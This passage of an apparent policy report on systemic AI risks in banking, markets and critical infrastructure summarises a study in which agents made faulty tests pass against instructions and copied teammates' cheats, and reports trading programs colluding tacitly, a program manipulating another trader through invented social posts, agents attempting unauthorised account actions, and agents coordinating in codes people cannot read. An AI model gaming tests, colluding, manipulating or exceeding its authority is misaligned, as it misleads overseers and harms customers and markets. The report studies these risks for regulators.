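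An institution can lower *q* by using different models, so that what fools one agent doesn't fool the next. It can also divide the fleet into isolated groups. With ten equal groups, a fault that starts in one reaches at most about 58 agents. Nagaraj and Lee warn that an attacker who gets into all ten groups undoes this protection.

They add that one agent can pass on harm by persuading another, without breaking into anything. Under certain conditions, the *β* values for technical links and persuasion add together. If technical links have a *β* of 0.5 and persuasion has 0.6, each looks safe alone, but their total of 1.1 is above the threshold. An audit of shared passwords and tools would miss this risk because it covers only the technical links.

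The formula assumes that links are random and that every agent is about equally well connected. But in payment systems a few large institutions deal with nearly everyone, and such hubs can let a fault spread more easily than the formula suggests. The threshold is a good reason to count connections, but nobody can yet say whether the banking sector is above or below it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

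There is some experimental evidence that agents pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it took part in. Most of the experiments ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

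When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of each member's earlier work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this mainly to one sentence telling the agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

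Rejecting cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before a cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, compared with 82% when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record.

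The experiment closest to a whole sector used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one cheat and 64 honest agents in each network. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three further rounds when the honest agents gave no warnings, but ended at 12% when they did. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The warnings may explain part of that gap, since agents in the warned networks had fewer cheating neighbours and more reason not to cheat.

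It is doubtful how much of this would apply to banks. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. On a second problem in the network experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task. It also depended on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Nearly all the agents in the networks shared the weaknesses of a single model, so the experiment mixes contagion with common exposure.

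The biggest difference is that Vaid's agents could read each other's work, which agents at rival banks normally can't. The results are therefore more relevant to contagion inside one institution. For example, the invented payment-repair agent reads past payments when it looks for the right account. If an earlier wrong repair drew no complaint, the agent may take it as an accepted precedent and copy it. Similar contagion between banks would need something their agents all read, such as a supplier's shared library of past solutions.

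### How concentrated are the suppliers?

British financial firms increasingly buy the AI they depend on most. In 2026, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). These figures come from the Bank of England and FCA survey discussed earlier, and they count systems rather than firms. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, so a few large buyers could have a big effect on the overall share.

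Three providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the survey. CMS's *BoE/FCA* reports that in 2024 the top three accounted for 73% of reported cloud providers but 44% of reported model providers. The model figure may understate concentration, because a list of direct suppliers can hide a shared dependence. For example, ten banks might buy fraud software from ten small companies that all rent the same model, which runs in one company's data centres.

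Few firms could trace such a chain. Only 24% reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Most (81%) relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A contract may get a bank compensation after an outage, but it doesn't restore the service.

Even an honest assurance can be incomplete. Reed and colleagues explain that a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how a bank will use it, and the bank may never hear about those weaknesses. One or more other companies may have adapted the model before it reached the bank. Some risks come from how the companies' work combines and appear only once the bank starts using the system.

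In the survey, 40% of firms rated critical dependence on third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

### Who supervises the suppliers?

A bank's supervisor can order the bank to manage its suppliers, but this doesn't address the risk of hundreds of banks depending on the same supplier. The European Union and Britain have therefore begun to oversee the most important suppliers directly.

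The EU oversees some of the technology providers that financial firms rely on under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any outside company selling cloud computing, software, data analytics or network services to a financial firm counts as a technology provider, but only "critical" ones come under EU-level oversight. Three European authorities, including the securities markets authority ESMA, choose the critical providers using registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They consider how important the provider is to the financial system, whether it supports critical functions, and how easily customers could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The authorities then examine whether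 the provider manages its own risks properly.

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and SAP. None of them is mainly a developer of AI models, as OpenAI and Anthropic are. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) argues that some missing companies could have met the criteria, and notes that a global outage occurred on the day the list came out. The firm suggests that the authorities could reach suppliers' suppliers by examining how the listed companies subcontract. For instance, FIS is on the list and is building its financial crime agent with Anthropic, so the authorities could ask FIS how it checks Anthropic's model.

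In Britain, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them jointly. The rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury made the first designations only on 13 July 2026, for the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The regulators are still consulting on how to recover the cost of the oversight (Financial News, 2026, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*).

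None of the nine is a standalone AI developer either. Google, Microsoft and Amazon supply AI models through their clouds, but supervision may not cover all of those models, because the Treasury says that oversight applies only to specific systemic services, not to everything a company sells. A cloud service could also run without interruption and pass every reliability test while the model it delivers has started making mistakes. Under both regimes, the banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

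### Are many small suppliers any safer?

A large supplier can afford more engineers, spare data centres and better security than a small one, so splitting the market among smaller suppliers might cause more failures than it prevented. techUK, the British technology trade body, makes the related argument that British finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as it has capability, control and choice. techUK's members sell that technology, but the point about reliability should still be addressed.

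Suppose 100 banks each use a different small supplier, which has a 1% chance a year of stopping its bank. If the banks moved to a single large supplier with a 0.2% chance a year of stopping all 100, the average number of bank stoppages would fall from one a year to one every five years. But all 100 banks would stop together about once in 500 years.

With these numbers, the large supplier is the worse choice only if stopping all 100 banks together does more than five times as much harm as stopping each of them once at different times. That is almost certainly not the case for software that drafts daily reports. It might be for payments, because customers can normally switch to another bank's card or account, but couldn't if all the banks failed together. Large suppliers also attract attackers because, as Nagaraj and Lee note, the gain from an attack can grow with the number of users while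 the resources it takes stay the same.

An individual bank has little reason to consider any of this. Each of the 100 banks sees its own risk fall from 1% to 0.2% and signs the contract. This is the best argument for supervising the sector as a whole, but it doesn't justify forcing banks to use small suppliers, which may not be independent if they all rent from the same three clouds. The AWS outage of October 2025, for example, took down many companies' apps at once.

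A more promising approach is to keep the large supplier but have an independent alternative for the few services where a joint failure would do the most harm. Form3, which processes payments for banks, runs its services on several cloud providers so that losing one shouldn't stop the payments. This is expensive, and it protects only against a cloud failure, since a faulty AI model would make the same mistakes on every cloud it ran on.

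## Could AI systems speed up a bank run or a market fall?

Many AI systems can cause harm together even when none of them has a fault. When customers hear that a bank may be in trouble, each does well to move their savings elsewhere, but the bank has lent out most of the money and can't pay everyone at once. The FPC considered this kind of harm in November 2026. Business Quarter reports the FPC's view that AI agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if each system pursues the objective its owner intended.

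### A run that takes ten minutes

Suppose a bank has £40 billion of deposits. It keeps £6 billion in cash, which it can pay out at once, and £12 billion in government bonds, which take three hours to turn into cash. AI agents manage £10 billion of the deposits for customers who have told them to keep the money safe and find the best interest rate.

1. At 11:00 the bank's share price drops after a rumour, and the bank starts raising cash against its bonds.
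2. The agents all watch share prices, and each concludes that its customer's money would be safer elsewhere.
3. Over the next ten minutes they send instant transfers for the full £10 billion.
4. At 11:06 the bank runs out of cash and transfers begin to fail.
5. Customers without agents read about the failed transfers and try to withdraw their money too.

The money from the bonds would have arrived at 14:00. The bank had £18 billion to meet £10 billion of withdrawals, so a slower run would not have closed it. If customers withdraw *D* evenly over *T* hours, and the bank has cash *C* and needs *τ* hours to raise more, it stays open as long as:

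*D* × *τ* / *T* ≤ *C*

With these numbers *T* has to be at least five hours. Human customers might well have taken that long.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the American central bank), gave a similar warning in Milan on 16 November. According to 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), he said that agents could detect a gap in interest rates or a market signal and move money immediately. The resulting run might last minutes, leaving too little time for banks to raise cash in their usual ways or for supervisors to step in. Barr added that large banks had already found agents attempting unauthorised actions in retail accounts.

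Bank runs can already happen very fast without AI agents. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it before that could happen. The Federal Reserve's review, which Barr led, found that most of the customers were technology companies that were connected to each other and had far more in their accounts than deposit insurance covered. They had a strong reason to watch the bank closely.

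Most households don't watch their bank closely, and AI agents could change these households' behavior the most. An insured saver has little to fear from a bank failure and often ignores a slightly better rate because switching is a nuisance. An agent could do the switching for them. Banks rely on these deposits staying put, so they could lose a stable source of funding even if nobody panicked.

Agents might also make some runs less likely. A cautious agent could spread a customer's savings over several banks so that insurance covers all of it, leaving the customer with much less reason to withdraw. Whether agents slow withdrawals or speed them up probably depends on what their owners ask for, and there is little data yet. The ten-minute run is still hypothetical. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, notes in the speech *Agents of change* that consumers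 had so far mostly used agents for recommendations and carried out the transactions themselves.

### Selling that causes more selling

A market fall can cause further falls in much the same way. Suppose a fund owns £100 million of shares, bought with £20 million of its investors' money and £80 million of loans. Its lender caps the value of the shares at five times the investors' stake, and an AI agent manages the fund within that limit.

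If the shares fall by 2%, they are worth £98 million and the investors' stake shrinks to £18 million. The fund is now allowed to own only £90 million of shares, so the agent sells £8 million. That protects the lender and keeps the fund in business. But if many funds have the same limit, their sales push the price down again, and they all have to sell more.

If each 1% fall triggers enough selling to lower the price by another *k*%, an initial fall of *s* grows to a total of:

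*s* / (1 − *k*)

A 2% fall ends at 4% if *k* is 0.5 and at 20% if *k* is 0.9. At 1 or above, the formula gives no limit, and the price keeps falling until somebody buys for a different reason. It therefore matters how many traders would respond differently, because *k* stays low if half of them buy when prices drop.

Traders can follow similar strategies without AI. The Bank of England's November report describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. The Bank's market contacts suggested that these funds' sales had contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs, though the effect on other markets was limited. AI could make traders' strategies more similar. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports Barr's concern about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data.

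### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The most famous fast market fall involved programs that followed fixed rules. At its low on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares was about 1,000 points, or 9%, below the previous day's close. More than half of that loss came within a few minutes, and the index soon regained most of that sudden drop. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the SEC and the regulator of futures markets, reconstructs the fall almost second by second.

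A fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and then tried to sell them. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holding by only about 200, because they were mostly selling to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund company's program sold faster.

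Unlike Knight Capital's router, this program did what its owner had asked. It used trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but volume was misleading during those minutes.

The futures exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and began to recover. Individual shares did worse, partly because many trading firms' systems had automatically paused as a precaution, leaving almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their level moments earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

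Experts still disagree about how much the fund company was to blame for the crash. The exchange disputed the report's emphasis, and in 2015 American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he never meant to execute. Whoever was most to blame, the crash shows that programs with different owners and aims can drive a price down together.

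### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Economists call it *herding* when traders ignore what they know and copy others. If language models herd more than people do, giving them money to manage would make bubbles and crashes more likely. In the best-known experiment on this, two Federal Reserve economists had language models repeat a laboratory test of financial professionals, and the models herded less than the professionals had (Hansen and Lee, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2025).

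In the test, an asset is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. Traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each sees the earlier trades and gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. In a simplified version, the price starts at 50, rises to 70 after the first trader buys, and reaches about 84 after the second buys. Suppose the third trader gets a hint that the asset is worthless. Two good hints and one bad one give the asset an expected value of 70, so the trader should sell at 84, but a trader who follows the crowd buys.

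The professionals had made the rational choice about half the time, while the language models made it in roughly 60% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, summarises the result by saying that the models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. Hansen and Lee also found that models would herd if the instructions told them to maximise profit and the situation made copying worthwhile, so the wording of a prompt can affect whether they herd.

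This is good evidence against the fear that models readily follow other traders. It is much weaker evidence about the danger of similar models, because the experiment gave each trader a *different* hint. In the invented bank run, every agent saw the same share price. Agents that follow their own information will then all do the same thing without copying anyone, so the behaviour that prevents herding could make the fall worse. Suppose 100 traders receive the same false warning and act on it as often as the traders in the experiment acted on their hints. About 50 would sell if they were professionals, compared with as many as 97 if they were copies of the most rational model.

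Lee also co-wrote the argument that a large fleet can't dilute a shared fault. The two papers don't conflict, since one is about agents copying each other and the other is about agents sharing a fault. Nagaraj and Lee connect the two by arguing that if agents defer to each other more under stress, their behaviour becomes correlated even without a shared fault. The herding experiment can't rule this out because its traders faced no losses from earlier rounds, no lenders and no deadline.

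A second group of experiments supports the same conclusion. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues put models into a market where human traders often produce bubbles even though they know the asset's true value. Some markets contained copies of one model and others a mixture. The models mostly kept the price near the true value, but their strategies varied less than people's did. An earlier version, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), warns against using such markets to represent human ones. Less variety is not a problem while the models value the asset correctly, but in a real crisis nobody knows the true value, and a market with little variety may have few buyers if the models misjudge it.

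Other simulations do produce bubbles. The survey describes one with up to 1,000 investor agents, in which optimism spread until it became self-fulfilling, and another in which similar prompts led to correlated trading. In a third, changing the underlying model changed how the market behaved. These results are too dependent on the set-up to support a general claim that AI traders herd more or less than people.

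Data from real markets could answer part of this question. The standard herding measure compares the share of funds buying a stock with the share expected if each fund decided independently. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applies this measure to live trading by AI agents, and none that records coordination between agents at different firms.

### Cooperation without communication

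Trading programs can also learn to compete less with each other. 凤凰网财经 mentions a Wharton simulation in which programs gradually arrived at manipulated prices just by responding to each other's trades. The simulation appears to come from Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*.

Their simulated traders know what an asset is worth and decide how much to buy or sell. Each one learns by trial and error, keeping a table of how profitable each choice has been in each situation. Random orders from other investors blur the price. No program can send messages, and none has instructions to cooperate. The study measures collusion as:

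(actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. If the programs would earn £100 under competition and £200 as a cartel, and they actually earn £160, the score is 0.6. The programs scored clearly above zero in a wide range of conditions, and they did so in two ways.

When there were few random orders, a program could detect from the price that another had traded too aggressively. It responded by trading aggressively itself, which cut both their profits, so each learned to trade less aggressively. When there were many random orders, the programs could not detect and punish aggressive trades this way, but collusion still appeared. An aggressive trade sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the program then rated that strategy as poor and rarely tried it again. Because all the programs had this flaw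 in how they learned, they all came to trade cautiously, which happened to be profitable.

The second route is more worrying for a regulator because there is no agreement to find, even an unspoken one. But these were simple learning programs, not language models, and they practised in an unchanging market for far longer than real market conditions stay the same. The simulation also leaves out new competitors, who could profit by trading more aggressively.

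*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Collusion is different from a crash, but it keeps some of the trading programs' information out of the price.

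An agent can also learn to mislead others. In one simulation in the survey, a trading program controlled a language model that posted on an invented social network. The program learned to manipulate another trader that followed public sentiment, which raised the program's profit by about 50%. False rumours can also start bank runs.

### A prudent agent in every bank

Banks also have to decide when to send large payments to each other during the day. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether an OpenAI reasoning model could do this without special training.

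In one of Aldasoro and Desai's scenarios, a bank has $10 to spend and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment may arrive soon. The AI agent held back the small payments, because sending either would leave too little for the urgent one. It also chose sensibly between paying quickly and saving cash in the other scenarios. They conclude that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management.

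The tests used a single agent giving recommendations in a simple setting. Holding back cash for urgent payments makes it a good cash manager, but could cause trouble if every bank had such an agent. Suppose three banks have $5 each. The first owes $5 to the second, the second owes $5 to the third, and the third owes $5 to the first. If one of them pays, the money can go round the circle and settle all three debts. But if three agents each hold back their $5, nobody gets paid. Payment systems have long had ways to deal with this, such as asking banks to send a set share of their payments by a certain time, and human cash managers can phone each other. A test of these agents should therefore include several of them and a shortage of cash.

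### What Project Logos is meant to find out

Central banks are building a simulation of that kind for markets. In *Project Logos* (2026), BIS announced in June that it would work with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to observe language-model agents acting as portfolio managers in an artificial market. BIS aims to watch how the agents behave, compare them with programs that follow fixed rules, identify what makes their behaviour correlated, see whether they amplify stress, and test ways to change what they do.

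The third aim matters most for the disagreement about herding. If researchers vary the model, the prompt and the information separately, they can find out which of them makes agents sell together. Depending on the answer, a regulator could ask for different models or focus on everyone using the same data. The project has announced a report but no results so far. Its market will be artificial, and its agents will act as portfolio managers, not depositors, so it won't show how likely a bank run is.

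The Bank of England is considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give their AI agents more authority.

### Can a pause stop a run?

Stock markets already have a defence against falls that are too fast for people to follow. After the flash crash, American regulators tightened the rules for stopping trading:

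| Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| It falls 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| It falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| A large company's share stays at the edge of its price band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops for five minutes |

The first two halts don't apply late in the afternoon. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. For most of the day, the price band blocks trades in a large company's shares at prices more than 5% away from their average over the previous five minutes. A price limit like this stops absurd trades, such as the ones at a penny in 2010, while a halt gives buyers time to arrive and staff time to check whether a program has gone wrong.

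Trading halts can backfire if traders see them coming. In January 2016 China introduced rules that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Both were triggered on the first day of trading. Three days later the market closed after less than half an hour, and the authorities abandoned the scheme that week. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could trap them, and AI agents that knew the threshold could sell much faster.

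Breeden raises the possibility of similar safeguards for AI, including a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. A switch for AI traders alone would need care because it would remove buyers as well as sellers. In 2010, the trading systems that paused themselves deepened the fall in individual shares.

Halts work much less well for bank deposits than for shares. In a market, late sellers get a lower price, so people who wait for the panic to pass can do better. A bank pays everyone in full until the money runs out, so any hint of a freeze gives customers a reason to withdraw at once. Customers also need their deposits to pay rent and wages, whereas few people need to sell a share in the next 15 minutes. Freezing one bank could start runs on others. When President Roosevelt froze deposits in March 1933, he closed every bank in the country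 for about a week and let banks reopen only after the authorities had approved them.

Stopping a whole payment system would be even worse, because every missed payment leaves someone else short of money. Letting payments run while trying to catch the bad ones wouldn't help much either, because a bank usually can't recall a settled transfer the way exchanges could cancel trades made at a penny in the 2010 flash crash. Nagaraj and Lee's warning that monitoring can't remove the risk therefore applies to instant payments, which are hard to intercept in time.

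Setting a limit in advance on how fast agents can move money looks more promising. If agents at the invented bank could move at most 10% of the money they manage each hour, they would withdraw £3 billion in the first three hours. The bank would still have half its cash when the money from the bonds arrived, and customers could still pay their bills by hand. The limit would have to apply to all banks, since customers who wanted a fast agent would otherwise choose a bank that allowed one. Banks would also need to recognise an agent that logs in with its owner's password.

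Barr's proposals, as reported by 金融界, include technical limits on what agents can do and checks that the customer has explicitly agreed to each action. Asking for consent would slow a run, because some customers would be asleep or at work. But a customer who gets an alert that her bank may be failing, with an offer to move her savings, will probably agree.

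## What changes when AI runs power, water, transport or freight?

A bank can reasonably defend itself by slowing its agents down, because a transfer that arrives an hour late rarely hurts anyone. Operators of physical services often don't have that option, because electricity has to arrive the moment someone uses it and an aircraft already in the air has to land.

### Harder to undo and harder to stop

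When AI runs power, water, transport or freight, its mistakes can cause physical damage that operators can't undo by restoring a backup or cancelling a transaction. Amazon's support staff restored Grigorev's course platform in about a day, and stock exchanges cancelled trades made at absurd prices during the 2010 flash crash. But a burst water main needs physical repair, and if an AI system overloads a large transformer until it burns out, the operator can wait a year or more for a replacement even after reversing the command within seconds.

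Switching the system off can also do damage. If a water company suddenly cuts power to a big pump, the resulting pressure wave may burst the pipe. Air traffic controllers can stop take-offs but can't pause aircraft already in flight. Ryan's *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped take-offs nationwide on 13 November 2026. By early evening at least 827 flights had diverted.

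Electricity has the tightest timing because supply has to match demand continuously. When customers use more electricity than power stations supply, the grid's frequency falls below its normal level, which is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a British power line, and two large power stations and many small generators lost output. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz in little more than a minute. Automatic equipment then cut off about 1.1 million customers to protect the rest of the grid.

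Those customers had power again within about 45 minutes, but some rail passengers were stuck between stations for hours. AI wasn't involved. Around 60 trains had shut themselves down at the low frequency to protect their electrical equipment, and drivers couldn't restart about half of them until a technician arrived.

### AI in operational technology

Much of the operational technology behind these services is old, since utilities keep their pumps, switches and controllers for decades. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It warns that older equipment often lacks standard data formats and computing power, and that AI may be too slow for processes with strict timing.

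The agencies sort the uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery:

| Level | What is there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Sensors, valves, motors and their local controllers | Small models that detect odd readings or help keep equipment in a safe state |
| 2–3 | Control systems for one process or a whole site | Predicting faults, planning maintenance, advising operators |
| 4–5 | Office networks | Language models and agents that organise work and analyse data |

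Most AI systems near the machinery are predictive models, while language models are typically used for office work. This separation is only partly reassuring, because an office agent that schedules maintenance decides which pumps will be out of service next week, and it can leave a town short of water even if it cannot operate any valves.

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, partly because the models make things up. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to set thresholds at which control returns to ordinary automation or to staff. Operators should send data out of the control network rather than give the AI system a permanent way in. Some equipment now comes with AI built in, so operators should insist on being able to turn it off. CISA (2026), in a bulletin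 on the later guidance for AI agents, advises against giving agents unrestricted access to critical systems.

The advice to keep people in the loop is hard to follow in emergencies, when it matters most. The agencies warn that "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". In the British power cut of 2019, a person asked to approve an emergency action would have had about a minute to understand the situation. In practice, the advice probably means letting AI set targets that change slowly, such as how full a reservoir should be by morning, while simple controllers with fixed limits make the fast decisions.

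In 2018, Google built an AI system to control the cooling in its data centres. The system chose new settings every five minutes, the local control system checked them against the operators' limits, and staff could return to ordinary automation at any time. Google reported energy savings of around 30%. However, an error that leaves a data centre slightly too warm is less serious than an error in running a power grid.

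Because real faults are rare, most of a predictive model's alarms can be false. The agencies ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a water company has 1,000 pumps, of which two are about to fail in any given month. Its model catches nine in ten of the failing pumps and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones, so it raises about 50 false alarms a month and fewer than two true ones. The false alarms are a nuisance if an engineer inspects each flagged pump, but an autonomous AI system that shuts down flagged pumps would take about 50 healthy ones out of service each month to prevent about two failures.

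The model can also become less accurate without anyone changing it. If the company replaces its pumps and the new ones vibrate differently, a model trained on the old ones may flag working pumps as faulty or miss real faults.

All of this advice is voluntary, and most of it is ordinary engineering caution. The agencies' main worked example is a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Several contributing firms, such as Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, sell security products for industrial networks. The advice may still be right, but it rests more on judgement than data, because the agencies offer no record of accidents and no test of whether the measures work.

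### How trading agents might black out a grid

The most detailed account of how AI agents could bring down a power grid is an analysis of an imagined future, not a report of something that happened. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, assume a grid in which agents work at every level. Some buy and sell power for homes with solar panels and batteries. Others pool thousands of homes and bid on their behalf, forecast demand for network operators, or trade across borders. Trouble then builds up like this:

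1. A favourable weather forecast prompts several agents to buy electricity contracts. The price rises, other agents follow the trend, and news about the rise attracts more buyers.
2. Rival companies' bidding programs discover that when one raises its price, the others match it, so prices stay high without any agreement.
3. Trend-followers, agents that bet against the trend and agents that send misleading signals all react to each other, and prices swing unpredictably.
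4. Agents that can each see only part of the grid develop their own code for coordinating with each other. It is efficient, but people can't read it.
5. A software fault or an attacker disrupts the code. The agents stop cooperating, operators can't work out why, and a local failure spreads into a blackout.

The evidence for these steps is uneven, and nobody has observed or tested the whole chain. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation in which programs run by competing car-charging companies showed moderate collusion, and experiments in which agents invented their own signals. In one study of power grids, agents that chose when to communicate sent 30–40% fewer messages and kept the voltage just as stable. Real examples of the last step include Italy's 2003 blackout and the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, neither of which involved AI agents.

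Its weakest link is the one between the electricity market and the physical grid. A price bubble makes electricity expensive, but it can overload a power line only if the agents also change electricity use or generation faster than the grid's reserves can respond.

They could do this without a bubble or a secret code. Suppose AI agents manage the charging of 300,000 electric cars, and all of them start charging at 7 kilowatts when the price drops at midnight. Demand jumps by 2.1 gigawatts. At first, the frequency falls each second by:

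*f* × *P* / (2 × *E*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency, *P* is the shortfall and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning parts of the generators. With *f* at 50 hertz and *E* at 120 gigawatt-seconds, the frequency falls by 0.44 hertz a second. If no reserves responded, it would take less than three seconds to reach the level that triggered the British power cut. Real grids have reserves that respond within about a second, but operators usually plan them around the loss of the largest power station or cable, not around many cars acting at once.

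Since 2022, British rules have required new home car chargers to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before they respond to a signal, so that they don't all respond at once. Spread over ten minutes, a jump of 2,100 megawatts is only 3.5 megawatts each second, which a grid can follow easily. The measure is cheap and doesn't require anyone to understand the agents. However, owners may cancel the delay, and an agent told to get the cheapest power might cancel it for them.

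### The flight stoppage of November 2026

The FAA's nationwide stoppage on 13 November lasted more than four hours, the longest since the attacks of September 2001. Three days earlier, the agency had extended SMART, an AI planning tool, to the whole country. Many people wondered whether the tool had caused the stoppage.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) SMART AI system cost $875 million and uses weather, flight schedules and other data to predict congestion. According to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), an office near Washington sends SMART's recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers to consider, so the system is advisory. A month earlier, Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked for an audit because they worried that the tool might invent safety-critical information or interfere with controllers' decisions.

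Officials ruled SMART out the same evening. Sean Duffy, the transport secretary, said, "There's no possible way SMART would have impacted what happened," and pointed out that the tool has no connection to the two main systems controllers use to follow aircraft. That is a good argument, but the investigation had barely started. Duffy also said that recently installed digital equipment had kept working while older equipment had trouble. This second point has held up less well, because the trouble turned out to involve a brand-new router.

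Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress a fuller explanation on 1 December. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), technicians failed to install the router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. They returned on 13 November, and one of them "ultimately forced it through" even though a flaw in the fibre-optic line was causing problems. This caused a flood of messages, which spread through a backup copper line. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights, at times on both the main and the backup lines.

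*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the flood amounted to roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and that the network settled down once the contractor, L3Harris, blocked El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas. The recovery after the block is the best evidence about the cause, and much stronger than a denial from officials or SMART's developer, who all had an expensive new product to defend.

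The companies still disagree about whose fault it was. L3Harris (2026) says it worked with the FAA and its hardware suppliers to find the cause. Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that the company blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the switch from copper to fibre. HPE, which owns the maker of the newly installed device, replied that the device had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it, and that HPE isn't responsible for writing the software update L3Harris wants. These accounts are partly compatible, because a device can work as configured and still cause disruption if someone installs it on a bad line next to equipment that can't handle it. Duffy concluded that his department has to watch its contractors more closely, according to Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026).

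Even the size of the disruption is uncertain. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but warned that the stoppage didn't directly cause all of them. Burke puts the figure at nearly 10,000. CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million passengers.

Recording that weekend's stoppage as an AI accident would have been wrong, and blaming old equipment would have been only half right. The detailed explanation took 18 days. The timing justified investigating SMART but was weak evidence that it was at fault, because the FAA was changing many things at once and the technicians had installed the router that same day. The stoppage also lacks even the indirect link to AI that officials drew for the bank and NSA outages a few days later.

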